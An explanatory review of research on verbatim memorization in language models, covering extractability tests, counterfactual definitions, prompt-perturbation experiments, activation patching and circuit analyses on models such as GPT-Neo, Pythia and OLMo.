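# Trigger tokens, memorized text and general ability in language models

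## What verbatim memorization is and what it would mean to separate it

Verbatim memorization occurs when a language model reproduces a long passage word for word because it trained on that passage. A model trains by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It learns only general patterns from most of them, such as grammar or the usual structure of a news report, but it can recite others when a prompt gives their opening.

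Recitation has legal consequences. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on memorization research, a 127-page exhibit in the case showed GPT-4 reproducing large parts of the newspaper's articles when prompted with their first sentences. Models can reproduce private details from their training text in the same way. Developers would like to remove such passages from a model, or keep it from memorizing them, without making it worse at everything else. Researchers disagree about whether that is possible, largely because they disagree about what happens inside a model when it starts to recite.

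### How the test runs

The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code, contains a trademark notice that begins "The following are trademarks or service marks of Major League Baseball entities". A token is the unit in which a model handles text, such as a short word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a longer word. The notice's first 50 tokens, the prefix, end at "the silhouetted batter logo". The next 50, the suffix, start with "World Series, National League, American League" and continue with nicknames, uniform designs and slogans. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave the prefix to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, and it produced the suffix without an error.

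The model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Under greedy decoding, the program takes the most likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process has no randomness, so a given prefix always yields the same continuation and the test has a yes-or-no result. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token string *p* comes directly before *s* in the training data and the model, prompted with *p*, produces *s* by greedy decoding. Studies commonly supply 32 or 50 tokens and check whether the next 32 or 50 match the training text. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), an exact greedy match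 is still the most common measure in research and in technical reports for new models.

Verbatim memorization in GPT-Neo 125M is close to all-or-nothing. Stoehr and colleagues tested the model on 13,450 passages from the Pile. It reproduced all 50 suffix tokens for 442 passages, ten or fewer for 12,422, and somewhere in between for the other 586.

A model that fails the test may still have memorized some of the passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would generate each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They did the same for a later book by the same author that was not in the training data. Stretches more probable than anything in the later book's own prose covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but stretches likely to appear within 100,000 attempts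 covered only 12.3%. So a method that reduces the number of extractable passages may leave a lot of memorization in place.

### The parts of the model

All the models in this research are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-Neo 125M. "Lower" layers are nearer the input and "upper" layers are nearer the output. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

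Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the vector at the current position. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 heads in each layer. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

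Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so the prefix can influence the suffix only through them. The heads can also draw on the part of the suffix already written. When the model predicts the thirtieth token of the suffix, they can use the 50 tokens of the prefix and the first 29 of the suffix. What starts the recall may therefore differ from what keeps it going.

### Why a match does not prove memorization

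The extractability test does not check the "because" in the definition at the start. For example, in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) prompted Pythia 6.9B, another open model, with a fragment from a list of medical abbreviations that ends "AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:". The model continued with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", then moved on to ALT and expanded it in the same way, exactly as in its training data. The sequence occurs only once in that data, so this looks like memorization from a single exposure.

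The sequence almost certainly isn't memorized. Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and Huang and colleagues ran the same prompt on one from before training had reached the passage. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, this copy also gave the sequence verbatim. In the paper, Huang and colleagues describe the whole set of such examples and allow for "a close variant". Either way, the explanation is that the prompt sets the pattern and the expansions are standard names that appear throughout medical writing.

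Huang and colleagues sorted by hand the apparently rare sequences that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce. Texts assembled from frequent patterns, like the medical list, made up 8%. Templates, such as program code in which the prompt already contains the part that varies, made up 54%. Sequences whose pattern determines what comes next, such as ordered numbers, made up 17%. The remaining 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. One of these variants is a verse from the Psalms, which the model may well have memorized from copies that an exact search did not count.

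Longer suffixes reduce the problem. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model matched 7.54% of the first group and 1.84% of the second, which were false positives, so ordinary predictability would account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. This suggests that 50-token tests are reliable across many passages, but it doesn't show whether the model memorized any particular one.

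### The counterfactual definition

Testing whether a model has memorized a particular passage requires asking what the model would have done without training on it. Let *M* be a model trained on some dataset, and *M′* a model trained in the same way on the same data minus the passage. The passage counts as memorized if *M*, given the passage's prefix, produces its suffix and *M′* does not. A graded version compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the suffix. Carlini and colleagues knew of such definitions but did not use them because the versions then available required training hundreds or thousands of models.

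In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran a version that took less compute, retraining one model for a whole batch of passages. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) and found 151,598 documents whose first 25 tokens made it produce the next 25 exactly. Then they deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The retrained models could still complete as many as 40% of the deleted sequences. A much stricter filter, which also deleted any window of text sharing five consecutive tokens with one of those sequences, reduced that to about 1%, and the sequences that could still be completed were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

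Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates of the deleted text remained in the data, so the model had in effect trained on it. This seems right for the 40% figure, and Liu and colleagues themselves found near-duplicates for every surviving sequence they looked up. But the definition still has a problem, because "minus the passage" has to mean minus its close copies as well, and nobody has a principled rule for how close a copy must be to count. A filter that is too narrow lets *M′* memorize the passage from a copy, while one that is too wide also removes the ordinary phrasing from which *M′* could have predicted the words.

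Using an old checkpoint in place of *M′* saves compute, but the result is conclusive only when the checkpoint produces the text, which shows that the later exposure was unnecessary. When it fails, the reason may be the missing passage or the missing months of training. Huang and colleagues addressed this by training two models from the same checkpoint. The control model continues training on the original data. The treatment model trains for the same number of steps on the same data, except that a chosen new passage replaces some of it at regular intervals. The passages come from web text published after the Pile's cutoff at the end of 2020, and the researchers checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. Any difference between the two models then comes from the inserted passages.

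The pair of models is still an approximation. Huang and colleagues used far smaller batches than Pythia's developers, and windows of 256 tokens instead of 2,048, to fit the training onto a single graphics processor. The treatment model also needs a fair number of repetitions to memorize a passage, and it is trained on all of them in one short stretch, whereas copies from the web are scattered across the whole training run.

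### Two accounts of what a model stores

On one account, the model has a dedicated store for memorized text. Stoehr and colleagues hypothesize that the model might compute a signature of the prefix from its rare words and use it to look up the passage in a "memory of paragraphs". If so, particular weights or attention heads should matter for recitation and for little else.

On the other view, which Huang and colleagues favour, the model reconstructs the passage, using stored information about some of the tokens and ordinary prediction for the rest. In the baseball notice, for example, the model would have to retain from the notice itself that "World Series" follows the batter logo, but any model with reasonable exposure to sports pages might predict "American League" after "National League" without having seen the notice.

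How much of a passage a model stores doesn't settle how hard the passage is to remove, because that also depends on which weights store it. If the model reconstructs the passage from a few stored cues, and those cues sit in weights that do nothing else, deleting them breaks the recitation and leaves ordinary prediction untouched. A passage stored in full could be very hard to remove if it is spread thinly over weights that also serve other functions.

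### Four meanings of "entangled"

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization is "intertwined" with general ability, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeat the conclusion as an explanation of why attempts at unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen content) often make models worse. Words like "intertwined" and "entangled" can stand for at least four claims:

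1. The model computes memorized text with parts that it also uses for other text.
2. Better models memorize more.
3. Removing memorization from a trained model harms its other abilities.
4. No training method yields the abilities without the memorization.

The first claim is about how one model works internally, and the second compares several models. Using the same heads for recitation as for everything else does not determine how much text a model recites. A stronger model could share heads in this way and still recite fewer passages, for instance because its developers had removed duplicates from the data.

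The second claim doesn't imply the third either. Suppose that larger models are more able and also have more spare capacity, and that memorized passages occupy the spare part. Better models would then memorize more, but deleting the passages would do no harm. Some evidence suggests that removal can do little harm. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL. The number of passages the model could recite at 50 tokens fell from 4,800 to 1,103, while its predictions on a standard set of Wikipedia text improved slightly. However, they had picked heads that were dispensable on that same kind of text, so the result is weaker evidence about the model's other abilities. Claim 3 needs its own tests on a broad range of tasks. It also needs to specify the amount of harm, because a removal that reduces performance by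 a fraction of a percent and one that wrecks the model both count as harm.

Claim 4 doesn't follow from claim 3, since a finished model may be hard to clean only because of how its developers trained it. The Stanford AI Lab post argues that removal after training faces unavoidable trade-offs, but it also lists removing duplicates and redesigning the training objective as alternatives, so its authors evidently don't hold claim 4. Claim 4 does imply claim 3, because training a model and then cleaning it is itself a way to produce a model. A single removal that left every ability intact would therefore refute both claims.

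### The models, and why there are so few

Three models or model families recur in the evidence. GPT-Neo 125M is small enough for researchers to inspect weight by weight, yet it still recites a fair amount of memorized text. Pythia is a family of models, and studies of memorization mostly use its versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers released the checkpoints and the training data in the exact order of training. Researchers needed these to run the check on the medical abbreviations and to build the control and treatment models. The evidence on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, is less clean because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro searched for its memorized passages in OpenWebText, an outside reconstruction of a corpus that OpenAI never released.

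The need for public training data limits which models researchers can study. Without the corpus, they can't confirm that an output matches training text, count the copies, or train a counterfactual model. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for running their controlled experiments only on Pythia, and name OLMo as a family on which others could repeat them. The models with public data are relatively small, so most of what is known about the internal mechanics of recitation comes from models with fewer than seven billion parameters. Whether it carries over to the far larger commercial systems, including the one in the New York Times exhibit, is largely untested.

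## Changing words in the prompt to find what recall depends on

The simplest way to find out which parts of a prefix trigger recall is to change the prefix and see whether the model still recites the suffix. If it does so with a particular word missing, recall didn't depend on that word. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. The output is easy to read but harder to interpret, and several published results seem at first to contradict each other.

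### Replacing one token at a time

Stoehr and colleagues ran the test on GPT-Neo 125M. They took a 50-token prefix, replaced its first token with a random one from the vocabulary, and had the model generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding. They did this for each position in turn, changing only one token at a time. They scored each output by exact match, the number of generated tokens that agree with the original continuation before the first disagreement. They tested both memorized passages, which the model recites in full, and non-memorized ones, in which it gets at most ten tokens right.

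In one memorized passage, replacing the token "email" cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, even though the word is about 20 tokens before the suffix. The passage appears to be a sign-up form for a *Time* magazine newsletter, with a field for an email address and a box for refusing offers "via email". So the prefix contains the word twice, and the 20-token distance fits the first. If the first was the one replaced, the second "email", just before the suffix, wasn't enough for the model to keep reciting the passage.

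On average, though, memorized passages were harder to derail than the others. Stoehr and colleagues averaged the loss at each position over 50 passages of each kind. In both groups the tokens nearest the suffix mattered most, and the non-memorized passages lost more. (For these, the comparison has to be with the model's own output for the intact prefix, since they had at most ten tokens of training text to lose.)

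Both results can be true because one describes the most damaging replacement in one passage and the other averages over all replacements. Suppose replacing one token in a 50-token memorized prefix changes 45 tokens of the suffix, and replacing any of the other 49 changes none. The average is then 0.9 tokens. A non-memorized passage in which every replacement changes five tokens has a much higher average, even though no single token stands out.

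Stoehr and colleagues suggest that non-memorized text can easily "slip off" into equally likely paraphrases. If the most probable token has a probability of 30% and the next has 28%, almost any change to the prompt can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different word. In a memorized passage, the correct token is usually much more probable than any other, so most random replacements don't change which token ranks first.

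Exact match can also overstate the damage, because the count stops at the first wrong token. One of the memorized passages is a sign-up notice from *The Nation*, whose suffix starts "three actions in your inbox every week". With one token of the prefix changed, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week", then reproduced the thank-you line and the subscription offer exactly as in training. Exact match counts this as a complete failure. The model did fail to recall the baseball trademark notice, however. Its altered continuation mentions "the Koehlers" and Yamaha, but none of the league names. A large drop can therefore mean either that the model no longer recalled the passage or that it got one word wrong and recalled what followed.

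### Why other tests find memorized text more fragile

Two later papers report the opposite of Stoehr and colleagues' average. In *Beyond Frequency* (2025), 30 replacements lowered the memorization scores of memorized passages by 0.6 in Pythia 12B, but those of other passages by only 0.01. Much of this difference probably comes from the starting scores. The paper counts a passage as memorized if it scores above 0.5, and if the model could barely recite a passage to begin with, its score can't fall much. Stoehr and colleagues avoid this problem if, as it seems, they measured each passage against what the model had originally written.

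*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) proposes fragility as a general test for memorization. Its hypothesis is that random changes to the prompt make performance collapse abruptly on memorized text but decline gradually on other text. It illustrates this by comparing GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent to be in the training data. One poem and one news text are weak evidence for a general rule. The paper's example of a minor change is flipping bits at random at a rate of 2%, but if that applies to every bit of ordinary eight-bit text, it alters about one character in seven.

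The number of changes may explain the rest of the disagreement. If recall depends on three of a prefix's 50 tokens, replacing one token at random changes one of those three 6% of the time, while replacing 15 changes at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. A model could then usually recall memorized text after one change but often fail after many, without any difference in how it stores the text.

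### Changing the first sentence of *Harry Potter*

A random token usually makes the prompt ungrammatical. Huang and colleagues made more natural changes to the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, using Pythia 6.9B. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, most models with around seven billion parameters have memorized this sentence. The post's example prompt introduces Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive and stops at "proud to say that they". The model has to supply the ending, "were perfectly normal, thank you very much".

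| Change to the prompt | Did the memorized ending follow? |
|---|---|
| "Mrs and Mr Dursley", or "The Dursley family" | Yes |
| House number changed to ten, written "#4", or left out | Yes |
| "Oak Street" for "Privet Drive" | Yes |
| "Slytherin" for "Dursley", and number twenty-one | Yes |
| "Weasley" for "Dursley", "residing at four" for "of number four", and "that" left out | Yes |
| "delighted to assert" for "proud to say", "residing at four", and "that" left out | Yes |
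| "The Dursley family", and "pleased to declare" for "proud to say" | Yes |
| "Weasley" for "Dursley" | No: "expecting their first child" |
| "Kingsley" for "Dursley" | No: "the proud parents of a bouncing baby boy" |
| "glad" for "proud" | No: "only too delighted to have the young man staying with them" |

No single word is necessary for recall. The surname, the house number, the street, "proud" and "say" were each missing from at least one prompt that still triggered it. But replacing only "proud" with the near-synonym "glad" prevented recall.

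Closeness to the original wording doesn't predict recall either. When "Weasley" was the only change, the model continued with a pregnancy announcement, but when the prompt had two further changes as well, it gave the memorized ending. If recall depended only on how many words matched the original, the second prompt should have done worse.

A missing word also has a different effect from a wrong one. In the notes published with their code, Huang and colleagues report that the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of" is enough for the model to produce the whole sentence, including the address and "proud". So the prompt doesn't need to contain "proud", but replacing it with "glad" can still stop the recall. Perhaps "glad to say" is so common that its usual continuations outweigh the memorized one. A replacement test would then mix the effect of removing one word with the effect of adding another.

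Huang and colleagues conclude that recall depends on something more abstract than particular words, such as the kind of name or the general sense of the phrase. They also say that related substitutions are more likely to work than random ones, but they give only 13 selected prompts and no success rates. The examples show that recall doesn't require an exact match to a fixed phrase. They are weaker evidence that it depends on something abstract, because "glad" is as close in meaning to "proud" as "pleased" is, yet only "pleased" worked, and that prompt had other changes too. All ten successful prompts also keep either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive", which would fit a simpler explanation, that either name can identify the sentence.

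The failures may also be near misses. With greedy decoding, a prompt fails even if the correct token only drops from first place to second. The output alone doesn't show whether "perfectly normal" was still a close second after "glad" or had become very unlikely.

### How far into the passage the prefix starts

These tests changed the words of a prefix but not its position. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, instead used unaltered prefixes from different places in a passage. They trained three models from scratch, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of this was public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and the rest was educational web text. The book text included groups of 500 excerpts, and the models saw the excerpts in each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and filled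 the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once, so the researchers knew which words came at the start of the window during training.

They tested prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens, starting between 0 and 2,048 tokens into the excerpt. They call this distance the offset, so a prompt with an offset of 128 leaves out the first 128 tokens. They compared the model's next 500 tokens with the true text by Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the true text. Unrelated passages from the books score about 0.18, so a score near that is not evidence of recall.

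With 500-token prefixes at offset 0, the 8B model scored 0.965 on excerpts it had seen 128 times, and the 1B model scored 0.744. On excerpts seen 16 times, they scored 0.372 and 0.183 respectively. Given only the first 50 tokens, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts in the most repeated group.

Recall fell sharply when the prefix started at a later offset. In one example, the 1B model reproduced an excerpt almost perfectly at offset 0, but only the first few tokens at offset 128. At offset 2,048, it produced repetitive sentences about who had been "the first to" do something. At non-zero offsets, longer prefixes improved recall for models of all three sizes, but never to its level at offset 0.

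At offset 0, longer prefixes reduced recall in the 1B and 3B models, while the 8B model's scores stayed high. Xu and colleagues conclude that short prefixes from the start of the window trigger memorization best. But the suffix starts where the prefix ends, so changing the prefix length also changes the text the model has to reproduce. After a 50-token prefix, the target is tokens 51 to 550, and after a 5,000-token prefix, it is tokens 5,001 to 5,500.

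Under greedy decoding, a longer correct prefix can't reduce exact recall of the same text. Suppose the model starts from 50 tokens and recites everything up to token 1,000. When it reaches token 500, its context is the same as a 500-token prompt, so it continues the same way. The target's position in the training window better explains the decline, since the smaller models recall text near the start of the window better than text further in.

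Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the models use the earliest tokens as anchors for retrieval. The anchor could have been the special marker that opens every training document rather than the words after it, so they retrained the 1B model without letting it attend to the marker. Recall at offset 0 hardly changed, so the opening words were enough. At an offset of 50, recall improved slightly, by up to 0.08 in Rouge-L for prefixes of 750 to 1,500 tokens.

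They also trained models on excerpts whose first 4,000 tokens they had replaced with unrelated book text, which put the repeated part deep in the context window. After 128 exposures, the 8B model's score on the repeated part was 0.181, the same as for unrelated text, and changing the offset or the length of the prefix made almost no difference. But its perplexity on the true continuation, which is roughly the number of next tokens to which it gives a substantial probability at each step, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128. The model had become much better at predicting these passages even though it couldn't recite them, so a recitation test would have missed most of what it had learned.

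Recall doesn't always decline sharply with offset. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, found no such decline, even among the 5% of sequences the models had memorized most. It attributes this to a training method that leaves selected tokens out of the loss.

### Other text in front of the prefix

Users rarely give a model a bare prefix. Many commercial systems first retrieve a document related to the user's request and place it in the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured how such a document affects recall. They tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters on about 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile. For each passage, they calculated the probability of the 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, after a related document followed by the prefix, and after an unrelated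 document followed by the prefix.

They counted a passage as exposed if the log-probability of its suffix was above −16, or about one chance in nine million. They chose this threshold, which is far looser than greedy extraction, to capture borderline cases. In the table below, overlap is the number of passages exposed both with and without the related document, divided by the number exposed in at least one of the two conditions.

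| Model | Exposed with the prefix alone (32, 64, 128 tokens) | Overlap after adding a related document (32, 64, 128 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116, 384, 659 | 0.715, 0.880, 0.912 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87, 325, 582 | 0.677, 0.840, 0.912 |
| Falcon 7B | 44, 285, 571 | 0.725, 0.905, 0.952 |

Longer prefixes exposed more passages and made the result depend less on the document placed before the prefix. For Llama with a 32-token prefix, the published counts and overlap imply that 28 of the 116 exposed passages were no longer exposed when the related document was added, while seven new ones were. With a 128-token prefix, 24 of 659 were no longer exposed and 37 new ones were, so the total rose. Most of the changes involved passages close to the threshold.

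A few of the changes were enormous. When the prompt contained only the first three lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama gave the fourth line and the words after it a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. The probability rose to about one in 6,700 when those three lines followed a document that opened with a question about a word for lovers of silence. The probability of another passage's suffix fell from nearly 6% to almost zero after a question about plotting statistical factors. A model that seems unlikely to reproduce a passage when tested with the prefix alone may therefore still reproduce it in use, when other text comes first.

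The increase with prefix length may not be entirely due to memorization. In one of the published examples, the prefix contains a whole forum post about a video game and the start of a second copy, which the suffix continues. In another, error messages for lines 600 and 602 of a program are followed by one for line 604. A model could continue both without having seen them in training, and a longer prefix gives it more to copy or extrapolate from. The study includes no unseen web pages for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase comes from copying or extrapolation.

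The form of the prompt mattered more than the retrieved documents. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix in a user's message and scored the suffix as the assistant's reply, measured memorization dropped substantially in all three models. In training, the suffix had followed the prefix without a change of speaker.

### Whether the results on prefix length conflict

Xu and colleagues found that longer prefixes could reduce recall, while Satvaty and colleagues found that they increased it, but these results are compatible. Xu and colleagues saw the decline in smaller models, with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens taken from the very start of the training window. Satvaty and colleagues tested prefixes of up to only 128 tokens, and most of their passages probably started partway through a window, because developers usually pack web pages into training windows one after another. Xu and colleagues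 also found that longer prefixes improved recall when they came from later in the window.

The results on position are harder to reconcile. Recall mostly persisted when a document was put in front of a 128-token prefix, even though this pushed the prefix deeper into the window. If exact position were essential, recall should have failed. The likely reason it didn't is that an offset removes the opening words of a passage, while a document in front only moves them. Passages that never had a fixed place in the window may also be less sensitive to being moved. Putting unrelated text in front of an intact book opening, and testing the models that were trained with that opening at the start of the window, would help to separate these two explanations, but neither study did this.

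### What a changed word can't reveal

Replacing a token can show that it matters, but not what the model computes from it. The model might use "email" as part of a signature to look up the newsletter form. Or it might use the word only to recognize a sign-up form, and then predict much of the rest using its general language ability. The random replacement might also have made some other kind of text more likely. Stoehr and colleagues found an attention head that attends mainly to rare tokens, including "email", but this is compatible with all three explanations.

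The test can also miss tokens that do matter. If either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive" is enough for the model to recall the sentence, replacing only one of them changes nothing, and a test that changes one item at a time would count both as irrelevant. Replacing them together would reveal the dependence, but a 50-token prefix has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to test. Even then, the output would show only that the combination mattered. To find out what the model has computed from a token, researchers have to keep the prompt fixed and change the model's internal state.

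## Replacing the prompt's internal states inside one model

Changing a word in the prompt changes everything the model computes from that word. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead leaves the prompt unchanged and overwrites one internal vector partway through the computation. If the next token changes, the model was using that vector. Huang and colleagues applied this method to memorized passages to find out which suffix tokens depend on the prefix and at which layers the model retrieves information from it.

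The study started from a prediction of the dedicated-store account. If the prefix produces an internal state that holds the whole passage, every token of the suffix should depend on that state, and the thirtieth token should depend on it as much as the first.

### How a replacement works

The procedure for testing one suffix token has four steps:

1. Give the model the prefix and the part of the suffix that comes before the token. The model predicts the memorized token.
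2. Run the same model on a random text from the Pile, and save the residual stream vector at one token position after one layer.
3. Run the model on the original input again. At the same position and layer, put the saved vector in place of the model's own, then let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Check whether the model still predicts the memorized token.

The researchers repeat this for every prefix position and every layer. A random text is very unlikely to have a similar vector at the same position and layer, so if the model still predicts the memorized token, it can do so without the original vector.

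The effect of replacing a vector depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the vector represents only the token itself, so replacing it amounts to changing one token of the prompt. By layer 9, for example, attention heads in earlier layers have already copied information from that position to later ones. A replacement after layer 9 leaves those copies in place and changes only the information that later layers can read at that position. If it alters the prediction, some later layer was still using information from that position.

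### Why "thank" depends on "Dursley" and "much" doesn't

The Stanford AI Lab post uses the first sentence of *Harry Potter* as an example. The prompt ends at "perfectly normal," and the memorized continuation is "thank you very much". Replacing the layer 9 vector at "Dursley" tends to make the model predict something other than "thank".

When the model predicts "much", its input ends in "thank you very". Only replacing the vectors at "very" and "thank" affects this prediction, while replacing the one at "Dursley" has no effect. Huang and colleagues add, in notes published with their code, that the prediction of "you" depends only on "thank".

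This fits the idea that the model reconstructs the passage. "Thank" is an odd word to follow "perfectly normal," so the model needs some information about which sentence it is continuing. After "thank," a model could complete the stock phrase "thank you very much" without having been trained on the novel.

The post suggests that the layer-9 vector at "Dursley" carries an abstract feature, such as being a character related to Harry Potter. That would explain why some altered prompts with other surnames from the books still worked. But the intervention can't confirm this, because a vector from a random text removes both the exact word and the abstract feature. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there, so the layer-9 vector may still identify the exact word "Dursley", and a higher layer may use only that. A better test would insert the layer-9 vector from a sentence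 about another character in the books. If the model still predicted "thank", the exact name couldn't be what mattered at that layer.

### The dependency score

Huang and colleagues condense the results for each suffix token into a score. A location *l* is a combination of one prefix position and one layer. They define *p*(*l*) as the share of replacements at *l* after which the model outputs the memorized token. For the suffix token at step *t*, the paper prints the score as:

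*d*(*t*) = 1 − max *p*(*l*), taking the maximum over all locations

The score should range from 0, when the token doesn't depend on the prefix, to 1, when it depends strongly on it. But with *p* defined this way, the formula can't be right. The model predicts the next token from only the top-layer vector at the last position, so replacing the top-layer vector at the first token of the prefix never changes the prediction. This means *p* is 1 there, the maximum is 1, and every suffix token scores 0. Yet the paper states that *d*(1) = 1 by definition, because the first prediction comes directly from the top-layer vector at the end of the prefix.

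The paper also measures how many dependencies a token has by counting the locations where *p*(*l*) is greater than 0.1. The threshold is meant to filter out weak effects, but under the stated definition, the count would include mostly locations that don't matter.

Both formulas make sense if they use the share of replacements that *change* the memorized token, *q*(*l*) = 1 − *p*(*l*). The score is then the largest *q* at any location, which equals 1 − min *p*(*l*), and the count is the number of locations where *q* is above 0.1. Suppose that replacing "Dursley" at layer 9 changes "thank" 95% of the time, while replacements anywhere else change it at most 5% of the time. The score for "thank" is then 0.95 and the count is 1. This reading also gives a score of about 1 for the first suffix token, as the paper says it should.

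The description of the training data seems to contain another misprint. It gives the frequency of inserted passages as one per 10 million examples, but the training runs covered only one or two million, so most passages would never have appeared. The paper's other experiments with this model insert a passage every 10,000 or 50,000 examples, so the intended figure is probably one in 10,000.

### How the trigger's influence changes along the suffix

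The main test used 50 inserted passages and treatment models that continued training from a late checkpoint of Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers. Some passages were ordinary text, and others were the same kind of text with the tokens shuffled. Huang and colleagues then repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B with 50 passages it had memorized from its original training data.

Later suffix tokens were less likely to depend on the prefix. Many depended on nearby words in ways that resembled grammar. For example, the object of a verb depended on the verb, and a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. Tokens in passages without a clear structure depended on more of the prefix, particularly its rarer tokens. Pythia 6.9B showed the same pattern.

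The tokens that did depend on the prefix still had about one dependency on average at layer 4 of the 160M model. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the trigger consists of abstract features from the middle layers. The objection to the "Dursley" result applies here too, because the finding shows that higher layers still used information from the prefix but doesn't identify that information. Layer 4 is also only a third of the way up the model, and layer 9 in the *Harry Potter* example is slightly lower in relative terms, since Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers.

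Some of the decline along the suffix comes from how the score works. The model predicts the first suffix token from a vector at one of the tested locations, so the score for that token must be about 1. It predicts every later token from a position in the suffix, which is outside the tested locations. The score could therefore drop between the first and second tokens even if the model used the prefix the same way for both.

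### What replacing one state at a time can miss

Huang and colleagues conclude that no representation of the trigger encodes the entire memorized sequence, and they take this as support for reconstruction. The evidence counts against a store that the model reads once, at the prefix, to get the whole passage, but it counts less against other kinds of store.

As with altered prompts, redundancy is a problem. The score is the largest effect of any single replacement, so it can't detect two vectors that are each enough for the model to identify the sentence.

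The score also records only whether the most likely token changes, so it misses a replacement that lowers the memorized token's probability from 99% to 60%. It may miss such effects more often at later suffix tokens, because the model becomes more certain of what follows as the correct text before it gets longer.

A bigger problem is that the trigger also influences later tokens through the text of the suffix. "Much" depends on "thank", which depends on "Dursley". The intervention alters the vector at "Dursley" but keeps "thank you very" in the input, so it measures only the name's direct influence on "much". If the model had to write the suffix again after the replacement, "thank" would probably be missing, and "much" might never appear. The result doesn't conflict with the large effect that Stoehr and colleagues found when they replaced the token "email", because they let the model write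 the whole suffix after the change. Their test therefore includes the influence that passes through the text.

A token that doesn't depend directly on the prefix may still come from memory. For example, a model might memorize a passage of random tokens and predict each token from the three before it. After the first few tokens, none would depend directly on the prefix, so the dependency score would be close to zero. But the model couldn't predict them from general language ability, because their order is random. It would be retrieving them from memory, with each group of three tokens triggering the next token.

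The results on structure give some support to reconstruction over this kind of chain. Unstructured passages depended on more of the prefix than ordinary ones did, whereas both should depend on it equally little if the model used a chain for every passage. The simplest explanation is that the model uses grammar and familiar phrases to predict the text when it can and otherwise relies more on the prefix. Tests inside one model still can't establish how many of the later tokens a model that had never seen the passage would have predicted.

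### Circuits for starting and sustaining recall

To account for redundancy, researchers can replace many connections at once and look for the smallest set that controls the output, which they call a circuit. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is the contribution that one component's output makes to another's input. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched GPT-Neo 125M for circuits that start recall and circuits that keep it going. The percentages they report imply that the model has about 32,500 edges.

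They took about 16 million Wikipedia passages from the Pile and kept the 4,047 for which the model reproduced all 50 suffix tokens. They then shortened each prefix until the model's output stopped resembling the training text. This gave them prompts where the model was about to stop reproducing the memorized passage, and they used these prompts to build two sets of paired texts.

The pairs for starting recall match such a prompt with a similar text that the model hasn't memorized. One prompt ends "is a South Korean fencer". The training text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who". For the paired text, about a South Korean sprinter, the model predicts a full stop. Lasy and colleagues copied internal states from the sprinter's text into the fencer's and looked for the edges that made the model predict the full stop.

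The pairs used to study how the model sustains recall each contain two texts about the same person. One text, "Marek is a Polish weightlifter.", follows the training text, and the next memorized token is "He". The other, "Marek is a Polish weightlifter who", follows the model's own preferred continuation and leads to "competed". Copying internal states from one branch into the other shows which edges keep the model on the memorized branch.

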